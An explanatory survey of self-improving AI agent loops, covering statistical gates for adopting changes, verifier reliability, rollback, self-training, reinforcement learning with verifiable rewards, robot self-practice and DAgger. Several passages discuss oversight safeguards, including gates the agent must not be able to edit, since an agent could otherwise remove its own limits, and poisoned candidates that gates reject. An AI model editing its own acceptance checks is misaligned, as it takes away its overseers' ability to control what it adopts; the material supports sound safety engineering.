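Evaluations are expensive, but stopping one as soon as the candidate looks good invalidates an ordinary significance test, whose error rate holds only if the number of tasks is fixed beforehand. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the loop checks the results.

The test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of their money on the candidate at each remaining task. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The loop adopts the candidate if the money ever reaches $20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best a fair coin flip, so no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average money above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%.

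Reaching 20 takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. With a stake of half, the money tends to grow only when the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks that count. A change that fixes six tasks for every four it breaks is a real improvement, but this gambler would usually lose money on it, no matter how many tasks there were. A gambler with a smaller stake could detect it, though more slowly.

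ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on small Qwen models whose prompts the loop edited, using 40 tasks to make the decisions and 120 others to audit them. In one experiment the initial prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement among noisy edits. The greedy rule adopted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. The betting rule adopted only the real improvement. The two rules reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion model, the betting rule did better on average, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as the betting rule in this experiment.

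In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied randomly from run to run. The greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. The betting rule adopted fewer than one change per run, but its caution also makes it miss some gains. When the hidden improvement was worth only 18 points, the betting rule gained 14 on average, while the greedy rule gained all 18.

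The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates may adopt five of them. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was chosen before the test and that the test tasks did not influence the choice. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates first, or reusing the tasks in later rounds, breaks these assumptions.

### Limiting errors across rounds

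A stronger guarantee would limit the chance of even one wrong adoption in the whole run. *SGM* (2025) describes such a rule as a statistical replacement for the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and the gate in Sengupta's SEA also limits the total risk. These rules can easily be too strict to be useful. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, one version of SGM's rule adopted nothing in 900 rounds and another adopted three changes.

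Gao and colleagues instead limit the share of adopted changes that are bad. Their method, TRUST, counts a change as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance ε. If a run adopts R changes and F of them are bad, TRUST keeps the expected value of F/R (0 if R = 0) at or below a chosen limit q. The experiments used q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, so the guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of adopted changes lower the true score by ten points or more. The guarantee doesn't limit how many adopted changes cause smaller losses.

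TRUST uses a betting test like PACE's, but the amount of money needed for adoption varies by round. Each round gets part of the error budget, and every earlier adoption relaxes the requirement, because one more mistake is then a smaller share of all adopted changes. By default, with 30 rounds, the first candidate has to multiply the money by 100, but after four adoptions a candidate has to multiply it by only 20. A language model reads the history and shifts the budget towards promising candidates. If it misjudges them, the loop can miss useful changes, but the guarantee still holds because the total budget stays the same.

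TRUST sets a higher threshold for adopting a change when the loop has already used the test tasks. It assumes that reuse inflates scores by no more than a set amount, but Gao and colleagues have no way to estimate that amount from data.

Tests of the greedy, PACE and TRUST rules covered two models and three benchmarks, with five runs each. On average, 45.6% of the changes adopted by the greedy rule were not improvements, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The final gains were much closer, at 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for greedy and 22.4 for PACE, and greedy finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six settings. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and 5.0 under greedy. For an agent that serves customers while it improves, avoiding such falls may matter more than an extra point at the end.

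*SAGE* (2026) reports larger benefits for loops that edit skill files. Its rule guards against noise in the average score and against edits that raise the average while the agent loses abilities it had. With the same evaluation budget as the usual rule, it had the best reported final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model. On LiveMath, the score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. The benefit was greatest where the usual rule had caused the most regressions, which may explain part of the disagreement with Hu and Tang, whose loops mostly kept what they had gained.

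A change can raise an agent's average score and still do a lot of damage. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 rules for itself, and the gate rejected 1,062 (46%). Most of the rejected rules helped with the problem at hand but damaged behaviour on a set of protected cases. The gate checked at most two protected cases per round, so the adopted rules probably caused some damage too.

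### Keeping the incumbent when the evidence is short

Under all these rules, the loop can end a round without changing anything. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) made this possibility explicit for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

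The method evaluates a new policy from records of the old one, without running the new one. It multiplies each recorded reward by how many times as likely the new policy is as the old one to take the same sequence of actions. From these weighted rewards it calculates a lower bound on the new policy's performance, and it returns the policy only if the bound is above the minimum. It uses a fifth of the records to find one promising policy and the rest only to test it. Testing two policies on the same records could double the risk of a wrong approval.

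The guarantee against adopting a bad policy weakens with each round. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) stated that the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The actual error rate was below 0.6% in all of the experiments. The safest version needed about 900 recorded attempts at a simple control task before it could improve the policy.

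This method cannot approve a repair for agent B. B never pressed "submit" in any recorded attempt, so every recorded reward is 0 and stays 0 under any weighting. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is too low when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. To credit new behaviour, the loop has to run the candidate.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) follows the same principle, adopting a new policy only if a test on separate data gives a lower bound above zero on its improvement over the baseline. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for harness changes and requires the loop to refresh its reference data after every adoption.

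### Effects that appear after the next update

A change can pass a fair test and still be a poor basis for later changes. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) tested this for weight updates, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted maths or coding problems and then retried the ones it had failed, and an automatic check kept the correct solutions. Each of the 64 runs built three candidates, training each on two of these solutions. Every candidate then went through the same kind of update again, three separate times.

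In the 32 runs with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate that scored best on development tasks averaged 0.02 points above the original model on separate tasks. After one more update, the average was 1.76 points below the original. Most of the decline came from Llama-3.2-3B, which fell from +0.28 to −3.16, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had already lost about 3.4 points after the first update, and were down 7.7 and 5.9 points after the second. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive.

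Immediate tests did detect the damage in two models. The average over all three candidates for the first pair was already −0.7, so the neutral score came partly from selection. The cause of the later decline is unclear. Training for fewer steps or on more solutions did not clearly help. Dutta and colleagues also could not show that the loss depended on the first update rather than on the training recipe itself, which presented two solutions 400 times in total. Less extreme recipes may do less damage.

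A loop could guard against this by running a trial update on each candidate before adopting it, but that multiplies the amount of training. Keeping the original model is also a serious alternative, since a stricter gate in the same study, which adopted about a fifth of the selected candidates, did no better than never updating.

### How much an agent may grow

Repeated changes can also make an agent so flexible that a good score is weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labelling of 20 different numbers, including a random one, so a perfect score on 20 examples is then no evidence that the program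 will classify the next number correctly.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Some learners are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best predictor available to them, whatever the distribution of the data. According to the main theorem, such guarantees still hold after self-modification if and only if the VC dimension is bounded for the whole collection of predictors that the agent could reach under its own acceptance rule. Bounding it for each version separately is not enough, because the collection of all versions can still have unbounded VC dimension.

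The proposed rule adopts a candidate only if it belongs to a family fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most K, and its error on n validation examples is at least 2ε + τ lower than the current agent's. Here ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The loop can reuse the validation set because the bound covers the whole family at once. The agent must not be able to change the acceptance rule, or it could remove the cap on VC dimension.

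The required improvement is large. With K = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.11, so the error has to fall by more than 22 percentage points. Limiting a language-model agent's prompt to 1,000 characters caps the VC dimension, but the cap can be as high as several thousand, and the required improvement then exceeds 100 percentage points. The theorem is a reason to worry about harnesses that grow without limit, but it doesn't give a usable threshold for them. Without a cap, it implies only that no guarantee covers every distribution, not that the agent will get worse.

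### Measuring whether a loop can undo its mistakes

Every acceptance rule makes some mistakes, so it matters how easily the loop can reverse them. Wang and Qi propose measuring two quantities before a change goes live without human involvement.

Wang and Qi define a verifier's strength as its agreement with a trusted reference on the same trajectories. They measure it with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same answer. On airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark, the reference was a program that checked the final state of the booking database. A language-model judge scored 0.70, passing 10% of the failed trajectories and rejecting 21% of the good ones. A check that compared the agent's actions with a model solution scored 0.67, but passed 21% of the failed trajectories and rejected 12% of the good ones. Because the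 second verifier passed about twice as many failures despite its similar score, Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on false approvals where these are harmful.

They also found a verifier on their own platform that had stopped working without anyone noticing. This judge was supposed to score training sets for diversity and penalise those dominated by a few tasks. In its deployed setting, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data. Nine of 37 configurations showed this behaviour, and none reported an error. Removing the property being scored from the input and checking whether the score changes detects the failure with little effort. A more specific instruction, to score at most 0.10 if one task supplies over half of the examples, fixed the judge.

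Whether weaker verifiers lead to worse adoptions is less certain. Wang and Qi corrupted the reference verdicts at random and let the loop choose among eight candidate prompts. The loss rose from 0 with perfect verdicts to 6.7 points with meaningless ones, but with only 20 test tasks the increase could be due to chance. They estimate that a clear answer would require about 220 tasks.

Recoverability is how cheaply the loop can undo a change, and has three parts:

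- whether undoing it needs a new approval, which is the case if nobody kept the old version;
- the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change;
- the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was live.

Because the agent behaves somewhat randomly, Wang and Qi also ran the unchanged agent twice, and the two runs had the same outcome on 95% of the test tasks. Restoring a saved copy of the prompt also gave 95% agreement, so the old behaviour returned completely. They then hid the old prompt and had a model write a change to undo the bad one, as a loop would have to do after overwriting a model's weights. Over three attempts, agreement averaged 16 points below the unchanged agent's level. The gate rejected all three, which would have left the bad change in place.

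While the adopted changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation. Eighteen tasks improved and 20 got worse, so the average score hardly moved. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund during that period, restoring the old prompt doesn't help that customer.

Wang and Qi conclude that the weaker of the two properties should limit how far a loop runs alone. A change may go live unattended only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the verifier to be strong enough. Otherwise the platform blocks the change and asks a person. They argue that without a saved copy, even a strong verifier's occasional errors would be permanent, and that with a weak verifier, rollback would only let the loop keep replacing bad changes with other bad ones. Storing an old prompt takes almost no space, so in practice the verifier will usually be the limit. The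 data don't establish how strong it must be, because the strength at which losses began to rise varied between 0.41 and 0.56 with the number of runs per candidate. The experiments also covered only prompt edits on one benchmark.

Restoring a saved prompt may not be enough to undo a change in a real system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that also covers tool versions, routing settings and the format of the agent's memory. If the new version has written to memory, the loop needs a memory snapshot from before the change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds search indexes and software dependencies to the list. It also treats every adoption as provisional, which requires recording which version handled each task so that engineers can trace a later failure to the change that caused it. Irreversible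 actions, such as payments, need stricter controls before the new version goes live.

### A gate that combines these rules

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) combines several of these precautions in one acceptance rule. The loop adopts a candidate only if externally checked correctness strictly improves and the candidate passes a security test. The agent's own confidence doesn't count, the tests must not be stale, the agent can't edit the gate, and any adopted change can be undone in one step. A program checked the rule on all 72 possible inputs and also flagged five deliberately broken versions of it.

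Soni then ran the loop on a small language model. Held-out accuracy rose from 20% to 70% after the loop adopted a strategy the model had proposed. The gate rejected a poisoned candidate that made the model more confident without making it more accurate, and another that lowered its accuracy. The loop adopted nothing on tasks a capable model could already solve.

A 50-point gain is too large to be a winner's curse unless the test set was tiny. But this was a single run that Soni scored with the project's own tests, and any rule would easily recognise a gain this large. The poisoned candidate was also an easy case, because the gate ignores confidence and so can't be misled by it. The exhaustive check proves that the gate handles its inputs correctly, but a loop with this gate still needs enough fresh tasks to tell whether a measured gain of two points is real.

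## Training the agent on its own verified successes

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy as it was, so the loop has to draw and check N attempts again on every new task. Self-training puts the successful attempts to further use as training data. One round has four steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at each of a set of training tasks.
2. The verifier checks the attempts, and the loop discards the failures.
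3. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, adjusts the weights so that the agent becomes likelier to produce the attempts that passed.
4. The new version makes the attempts in the next round.

Two early versions for language models are STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) and ReST, or reinforced self-training (Gulcehre et al., 2023). Dutta and colleagues also tested updates of this kind, and some of them made the model worse one update later.

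### What one round can change

Suppose that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the model simply memorizes, so that after training it produces each attempt as often as it appears in the training data. Let π₀ be the old policy, and p its probability of success on some task. With enough samples, the new policy gives an attempt τ the probability

π₁(τ) = π₀(τ)/p if τ succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

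The training target is the agent's old distribution restricted to successes. Each successful attempt becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the agent's old success rate, and the different ways of succeeding keep their relative proportions.

Agent A completes the form in one attempt out of 1,024, and only one sequence of actions works. Training on a single recorded success is therefore enough for it to complete the form every time. Recording that success takes 1,024 attempts on average. Agent B has no successes, so it has no training data and its policy stays the same. If the verifier could check each screen separately, B would get training data for the first nine. It would then reach the last screen on every attempt, instead of one in 512, but would still fail there every time.

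Real loops draw few samples per task, so they miss some of the rarer successes. With eight attempts per task, a task with p = 0.5 almost always supplies a training example, but a task with p = 0.01 does so only 8% of the time. The training data therefore come mostly from tasks the agent already does fairly well. A rare method that works on an unusual problem may not appear in the data at all, and training then makes it even rarer.

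### Rewards instead of a filter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the failures too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual setup, in which an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and training raises the probability of rewarded answers. In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and the size of each push depends on how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

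advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. All eight are wrong in 99% of agent A's groups of eight whole attempts and in all of agent B's.

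Long tasks make this worse. A theoretical analysis, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), finds that the training needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer when the reward comes only at the end, and that checking the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) can avoid this. Checking intermediate steps also took agent A from thousands of attempts to eight samples per screen.

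### Sharpening and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, worked out how much self-training depends on the starting model. They studied sharpening, which means training the model to put most of its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Their loop has no outside verifier, and an answer's score is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

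This can help because a language model writes one token at a time and often doesn't produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer can be intractable. In the experiments, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, so an answer's probability was some evidence of its correctness.

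The supervised version draws N answers to each question, keeps the likeliest, and fine-tunes the model on these. It can only learn the best answer if that answer turns up among the N. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = the average over questions x of 1/π(y* | x),

where y* is the likeliest answer to x and π the starting model. Each term is the average number of draws it takes to see y* once. If the best answer has probability 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501, almost entirely because of the hard half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε², where ε is the share of questions on which it may fail. The supervised version comes close to this minimum.

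An algorithm can avoid the dependence on C by choosing which answers to try. Huang and colleagues analyse one that trains as it goes and gives a bonus for exploring. The number of samples it needs depends on how hard the family of possible models is to explore, rather than on how often the starting model produces the best answer. In their example family, an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of d known features. All answers share the same weights, so the algorithm can use the answers it has tried to estimate how good an untried answer is. In this family, C can grow exponentially with d, but the number of samples needed for exploration grows only polynomially.

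Huang and colleagues call the example stylized, and it assumes that the best answer is more likely than the runner-up by a clear margin. The result proves that coverage isn't always necessary, but it doesn't provide a training method for agent B, whose attempts have all received 0 from the verifier.

A model's own probability is also a risky substitute for a verifier. Agent A's correct run has probability 1/1,024, while a run that ends with a common mistake on the first screen is far more likely, so sharpening whole runs would teach A to fail immediately. Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with a GPT-3.5 model on school mathematics. Their score favoured short answers, which are more likely but leave out the reasoning, and accuracy fell. Fine-tuning did improve the small model Phi-3.5-mini, raising its accuracy relative to its usual answers by 19% on harder mathematics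 problems and 2% on school ones. These figures are probably slightly too high because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

### Learning from other tasks

A loop can get further than the memorizing model for two reasons. The first is that real networks generalize. Suppose an agent presses "submit" on tax forms but never on insurance forms. Training on its completed tax forms may teach it to press the button whenever every field is full, and it may then complete insurance forms too.

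Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured this kind of transfer with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes complete video games from a one-paragraph brief. They first trained it on 111 reference projects from ten families of games, such as platformers. In each round, the model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 briefs, and they kept those that the game engine could start without errors. They then retrained the original model on both the reference projects and the new successes, and tested it on 25 briefs from four other families, including puzzle and horror games.

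| Round | Successes added to the training data | New-family projects that start cleanly | Also implement the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 14.4% |

Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole experiment three times, and the runs ended at an average success rate of 43.7%. Adding 67 extra copies of reference projects lowered the rate to 5.6%, so the gain did not come simply from training on more examples. The loop improved most at producing working projects, which was all its verifier checked. A separate model, whose verdicts never entered training, judged whether each project implemented its brief. By its verdicts, the share of working projects that also fit the brief fell from over half to about a third.

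The loop worked only when the verifier was strict. A more lenient check, which only opened the project and ignored errors in its code, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although just 73 of them started cleanly. A model trained on 67 projects chosen by this check did no better than the starting model.

Zhou and colleagues then used programming problems to compare the effects of accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct training solutions with wrong ones lowered accuracy on new problems by 1.6 percentage points. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the loop, while keeping the amount of training data the same, had no measurable effect. In self-training, a verifier can therefore reject many correct solutions with little harm as long as enough remain, but accepting wrong ones lowers accuracy. This tolerance for wrong rejections doesn't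 carry over to reinforcement learning, where a rejected correct answer gets a reward of 0 and training pushes the model away from it.

### Rare actions that become common

The second reason is that small probabilities can grow over several rounds. Suppose the loop keeps the best of eight attempts at every task, even if all eight fail, and the model learns to reproduce the distribution of kept attempts exactly. One round turns a success probability p into 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and r rounds turn it into 1 − (1 − p)^(8ʳ). Starting from p = 0.1%, the probability rises to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% over four rounds. Those four rounds use 32 attempts per task and reach the same success rate as best-of-4,096 sampling from the original model.

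In the first round, eight attempts at a single task would almost never include a success. The loop needs about a thousand similar tasks, which would yield about eight successes, and a network that can apply what it learns from those successes to the other tasks. This way, a behaviour that starts outside the agent's effective support can become routine, provided its probability was never exactly zero.

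In an experiment reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters initially produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training with a reward only for complete success failed, probably because almost every group of attempts contained no success. Training with a dense reward, which gives more frequent feedback, raised the rate to nearly 50%. The verifier therefore has to recognise partial progress, which many verifiers can't do.

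### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about how often either effect lets a model solve problems that the base model, its version before this training, could not. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. Best-of-k with a perfect verifier would have this same success rate. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls.

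Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The researchers also read answers to hard problems to check for lucky guesses, and found that the base models had usually reasoned correctly at least once. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raised the success rate at every k.

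The main counterexample is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes it as much longer reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks, with measures to stop the model drifting too far. ProRL raised pass@k at every k and solved some problems that the base model had never solved. Strozzi warns that the base model's zero success rates can mislead, because in Strozzi's own experiments some types of task with no successes among three to five examples proved solvable 5–38% of the time when there were more examples.

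Strozzi tested self-training with a verifier that makes no mistakes. A four-billion-parameter model wrote small programs that transform text, and the verifier checked whether each program reproduced the hidden examples. After two rounds of training, the model solved 53.0% of the tasks with eight attempts, up from 46.0% before training. With 64 attempts, it solved 61.5%, down from 68.0%. The starting model also solved more tasks with 64 attempts in all four repetitions of the training. The test covered one model, one small programming language and two rounds, so it provides little evidence about long training runs.

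A larger comparison suggests that much of the gain at k = 1 comes from finishing more answers within the length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they started from on physics and mathematics problems, with eight length-limited answers per problem. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Where the starting models often ran out of space, 82% of the change came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit, and giving them a longer limit closed most of the gap. Where the starting models had enough space, the trained models were right more often on problems both could solve.

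The share of problems that only the trained model solved exceeded the share that only the starting model solved by at most 2.1 percentage points. Even this may overstate the difference, because a model that fails eight times in a row may still solve the problem occasionally. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model appeared able to solve, and confirmed this for 3.5% of them.

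Three smaller results point the same way, with varying force:

- On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models lead up to k = 64, but that the gap narrows substantially by k = 256. Many of the facts were therefore already within reach of the original model.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "finds essentially no problems it couldn't" solve before. Its test had 30 problems, and the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is a single problem, so it is hardly evidence at all.
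- In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), training raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing only a few tokens in the base model's answers with the trained model's choices kept most of the gain and solved more problems at large k than the trained model did. Merely sharpening the base model's distribution did not reliably match it, so the training had changed particular decisions as well as making the model more confident.

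Other experiments from 2026 did find that models solved more problems at large k. Cai and colleagues trained five models with seven to eight billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They also sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the hardest problems it could solve and the easiest it could not. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 such problems before the reinforcement learning began. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. Because the solutions came from outside, this result supports giving a model a small amount of teaching before it trains by itself.

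The best evidence that a model can improve beyond its starting point through reinforcement learning, with no teacher during that stage, comes from *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its models translate programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. The researchers first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 8,579 further problems. Reinforcement learning raised the share of 300 held-out problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 85.7% to 96.3%. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model had not, and failed on only one that the fine-tuned model had solved.

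The check relies partly on language-model judges, and the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that these judges approved, so some of the 33 may be specifications that satisfy the judges but are wrong. In 99.2% of accepted answers, a separate proof showed that the two halves of the specification were consistent, but both halves could reflect the same misunderstanding. Still, a gain of 33 against a loss of one is hard to explain by noise or by better use of existing abilities alone. The task may have contributed to the gain, because the original model solved only 14.3% of these problems in four attempts and so had much more to learn from its successes than models already trained on a lot of mathematics.

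Training on successes usually makes an agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, but the agent often loses some of its rare successes. Such training has expanded what a model can solve when the task was unfamiliar or when outside examples supplied missing steps. To tell which has happened, a propose-verify-adopt loop can compare the candidate with the original model at a large k, on tasks with enough examples to detect a loss. Keeping the older version as a second source of attempts also guards against losing its rarer solutions.

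### Robots that practise

In robotics, human demonstrations are expensive, so training on a robot's own successes is attractive even if it adds no new abilities. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) combines selection and self-training. At the start of a task, a vision-language model looks at the camera image and draws the path that the robot's gripper should follow. The policy then repeatedly proposes five short sequences of movements, and a program picks the one that stays closest to the path. This selection raised success rates by 12.6 percentage points on average in simulation and 35 points on real robots, without further training.

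They then collected 656 successful simulated runs and fine-tuned the policy on them by behaviour cloning. Without selection, the new policy's success rate, averaged over four tasks, was 9.7 percentage points higher than the original's, about three quarters of the gain from selection. Most of the improvement was in stacking blocks, which rose 27.9 points, from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks improved by less than four points on average. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy proposes more varied movements on tasks that are hard for it, which gives the verifier more to choose from.

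On real robots, they compared this training data with the same number of demonstrations by human experts, and the two gave similar results on all four tasks. After training on 50 of its own successes, the robot picked up a computer mouse 65% of the time, compared with 60% after training on 50 human demonstrations. On inserting a marker, the gap stayed within five points at every amount of data. But each policy had only 20 trials, so five points is a single trial, and differences of up to about 30 points could be due to chance. The comparison shows that the robot's own runs are useful, but it is too small to show that they are as good as an expert's.

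Zhang and Shah acknowledge that their verifier can only choose among movements the policy proposes. In *SIME*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured how limiting this is by giving a simulated robot arm ten tries from each of 1,000 starting positions. The ten tries either all succeeded or all failed from about 91% of the positions, and all failed from 32%. Retrying rarely helped, as is the case for agent B.

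Jin and colleagues disturb the policy's internal representation of its camera or sensor input so that it tries a different approach, such as grasping a cup from the other side. The average success rate fell by 8%, but the share of positions without a single success dropped from 32% to 21%. For training, they kept only successes from positions where fewer than half of the tries worked. On one task, training on 40 of these runs improved the policy by 10.8%, compared with 2.1% for 40 random runs. Adding noise directly to the movements made the policy worse.

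Over five rounds, the gains from ordinary self-training faded, while self-training with added exploration kept improving. In a real cup-stacking task, the success rate rose from 34% to 48% with ordinary self-training and to 74% with exploration, over 50 tries each. This kind of exploration helps only if some disturbed version of the policy succeeds, and 21% of the positions still had no success to learn from.

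### What training saves

Even when self-training adds no new ability, it reduces the need for repeated sampling. Agent A takes about 2,000 actions on average to complete one form by retrying whole attempts, but only ten after training. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the starting model would need 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model on four game briefs that the starting model never got right in 32 candidates. Training also takes compute, so it saves compute overall only if enough similar tasks follow.

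Training also lets trial and error happen where mistakes are harmless. An airline could let its agent make eight attempts at each practice request in a copy of the booking database, check the results, and train on the successes. With real customers, the agent gets one attempt, and the system can't undo a cancellation or check it against a known answer. This rules out best-of-N on whole attempts, but the agent still benefits from having trained on its practice successes.

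Training the agent is less useful when retries take little compute. In Strozzi's experiment, going from eight attempts to 64 added 22 points to the starting model's success rate but only 8.5 to the trained model's. With an exact verifier and enough computing power for 64 attempts per task, the starting model was the better choice.

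## Learning corrections on the agent's own states: DAgger

Self-training needs at least one success to copy, and agent B never succeeds. The missing action has to come from an expert, a person or program that can do the task. The simplest way to use an expert is behaviour cloning, which records the expert at work and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state.

### How small mistakes add up

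Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps as long as it stays in states like the recorded ones. A mistake can lead to a state that the expert never visited, and the recordings then contain no example of how to get back. If the policy never gets back, the chance that it has gone off course by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over all the steps gives

(1 − 0.99¹) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37 steps off course.

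If the policy recovers at once, each mistake costs only one step, and the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

With a mistake rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers spends on average about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course because the policy has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake affects about twice as many later steps.

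More recordings of the expert may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to copy a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. Recording extra laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy trained to copy it often ended up right against an obstacle, a position missing from the expert's recordings, and stayed stuck.

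### The algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches. In the version by Ross and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step it follows the expert π* with probability βᵢ and the learner π̂ᵢ otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ on the task and record every state it reaches.
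4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states, and store each state with the expert's answer.
5. Add these pairs to D, which also keeps the pairs from all earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that scored best on validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop to 0 at once or shrink gradually. Some mixing helps early on, when a bad learner would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would rarely visit. With either schedule, the expert labels every state, including those where the learner chose the action.

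The kart controller, which received one lap of new data per round, almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,250 units long, the best DAgger policy travelled 3,030 units on average when β halved every round and 2,980 when β dropped straight to 0. Ross and colleagues suggest that the small difference arose because the expert's occasional moves freed Mario from obstacles, so the runs contained a wider variety of states. The cloned policy stopped improving at a much lower level.

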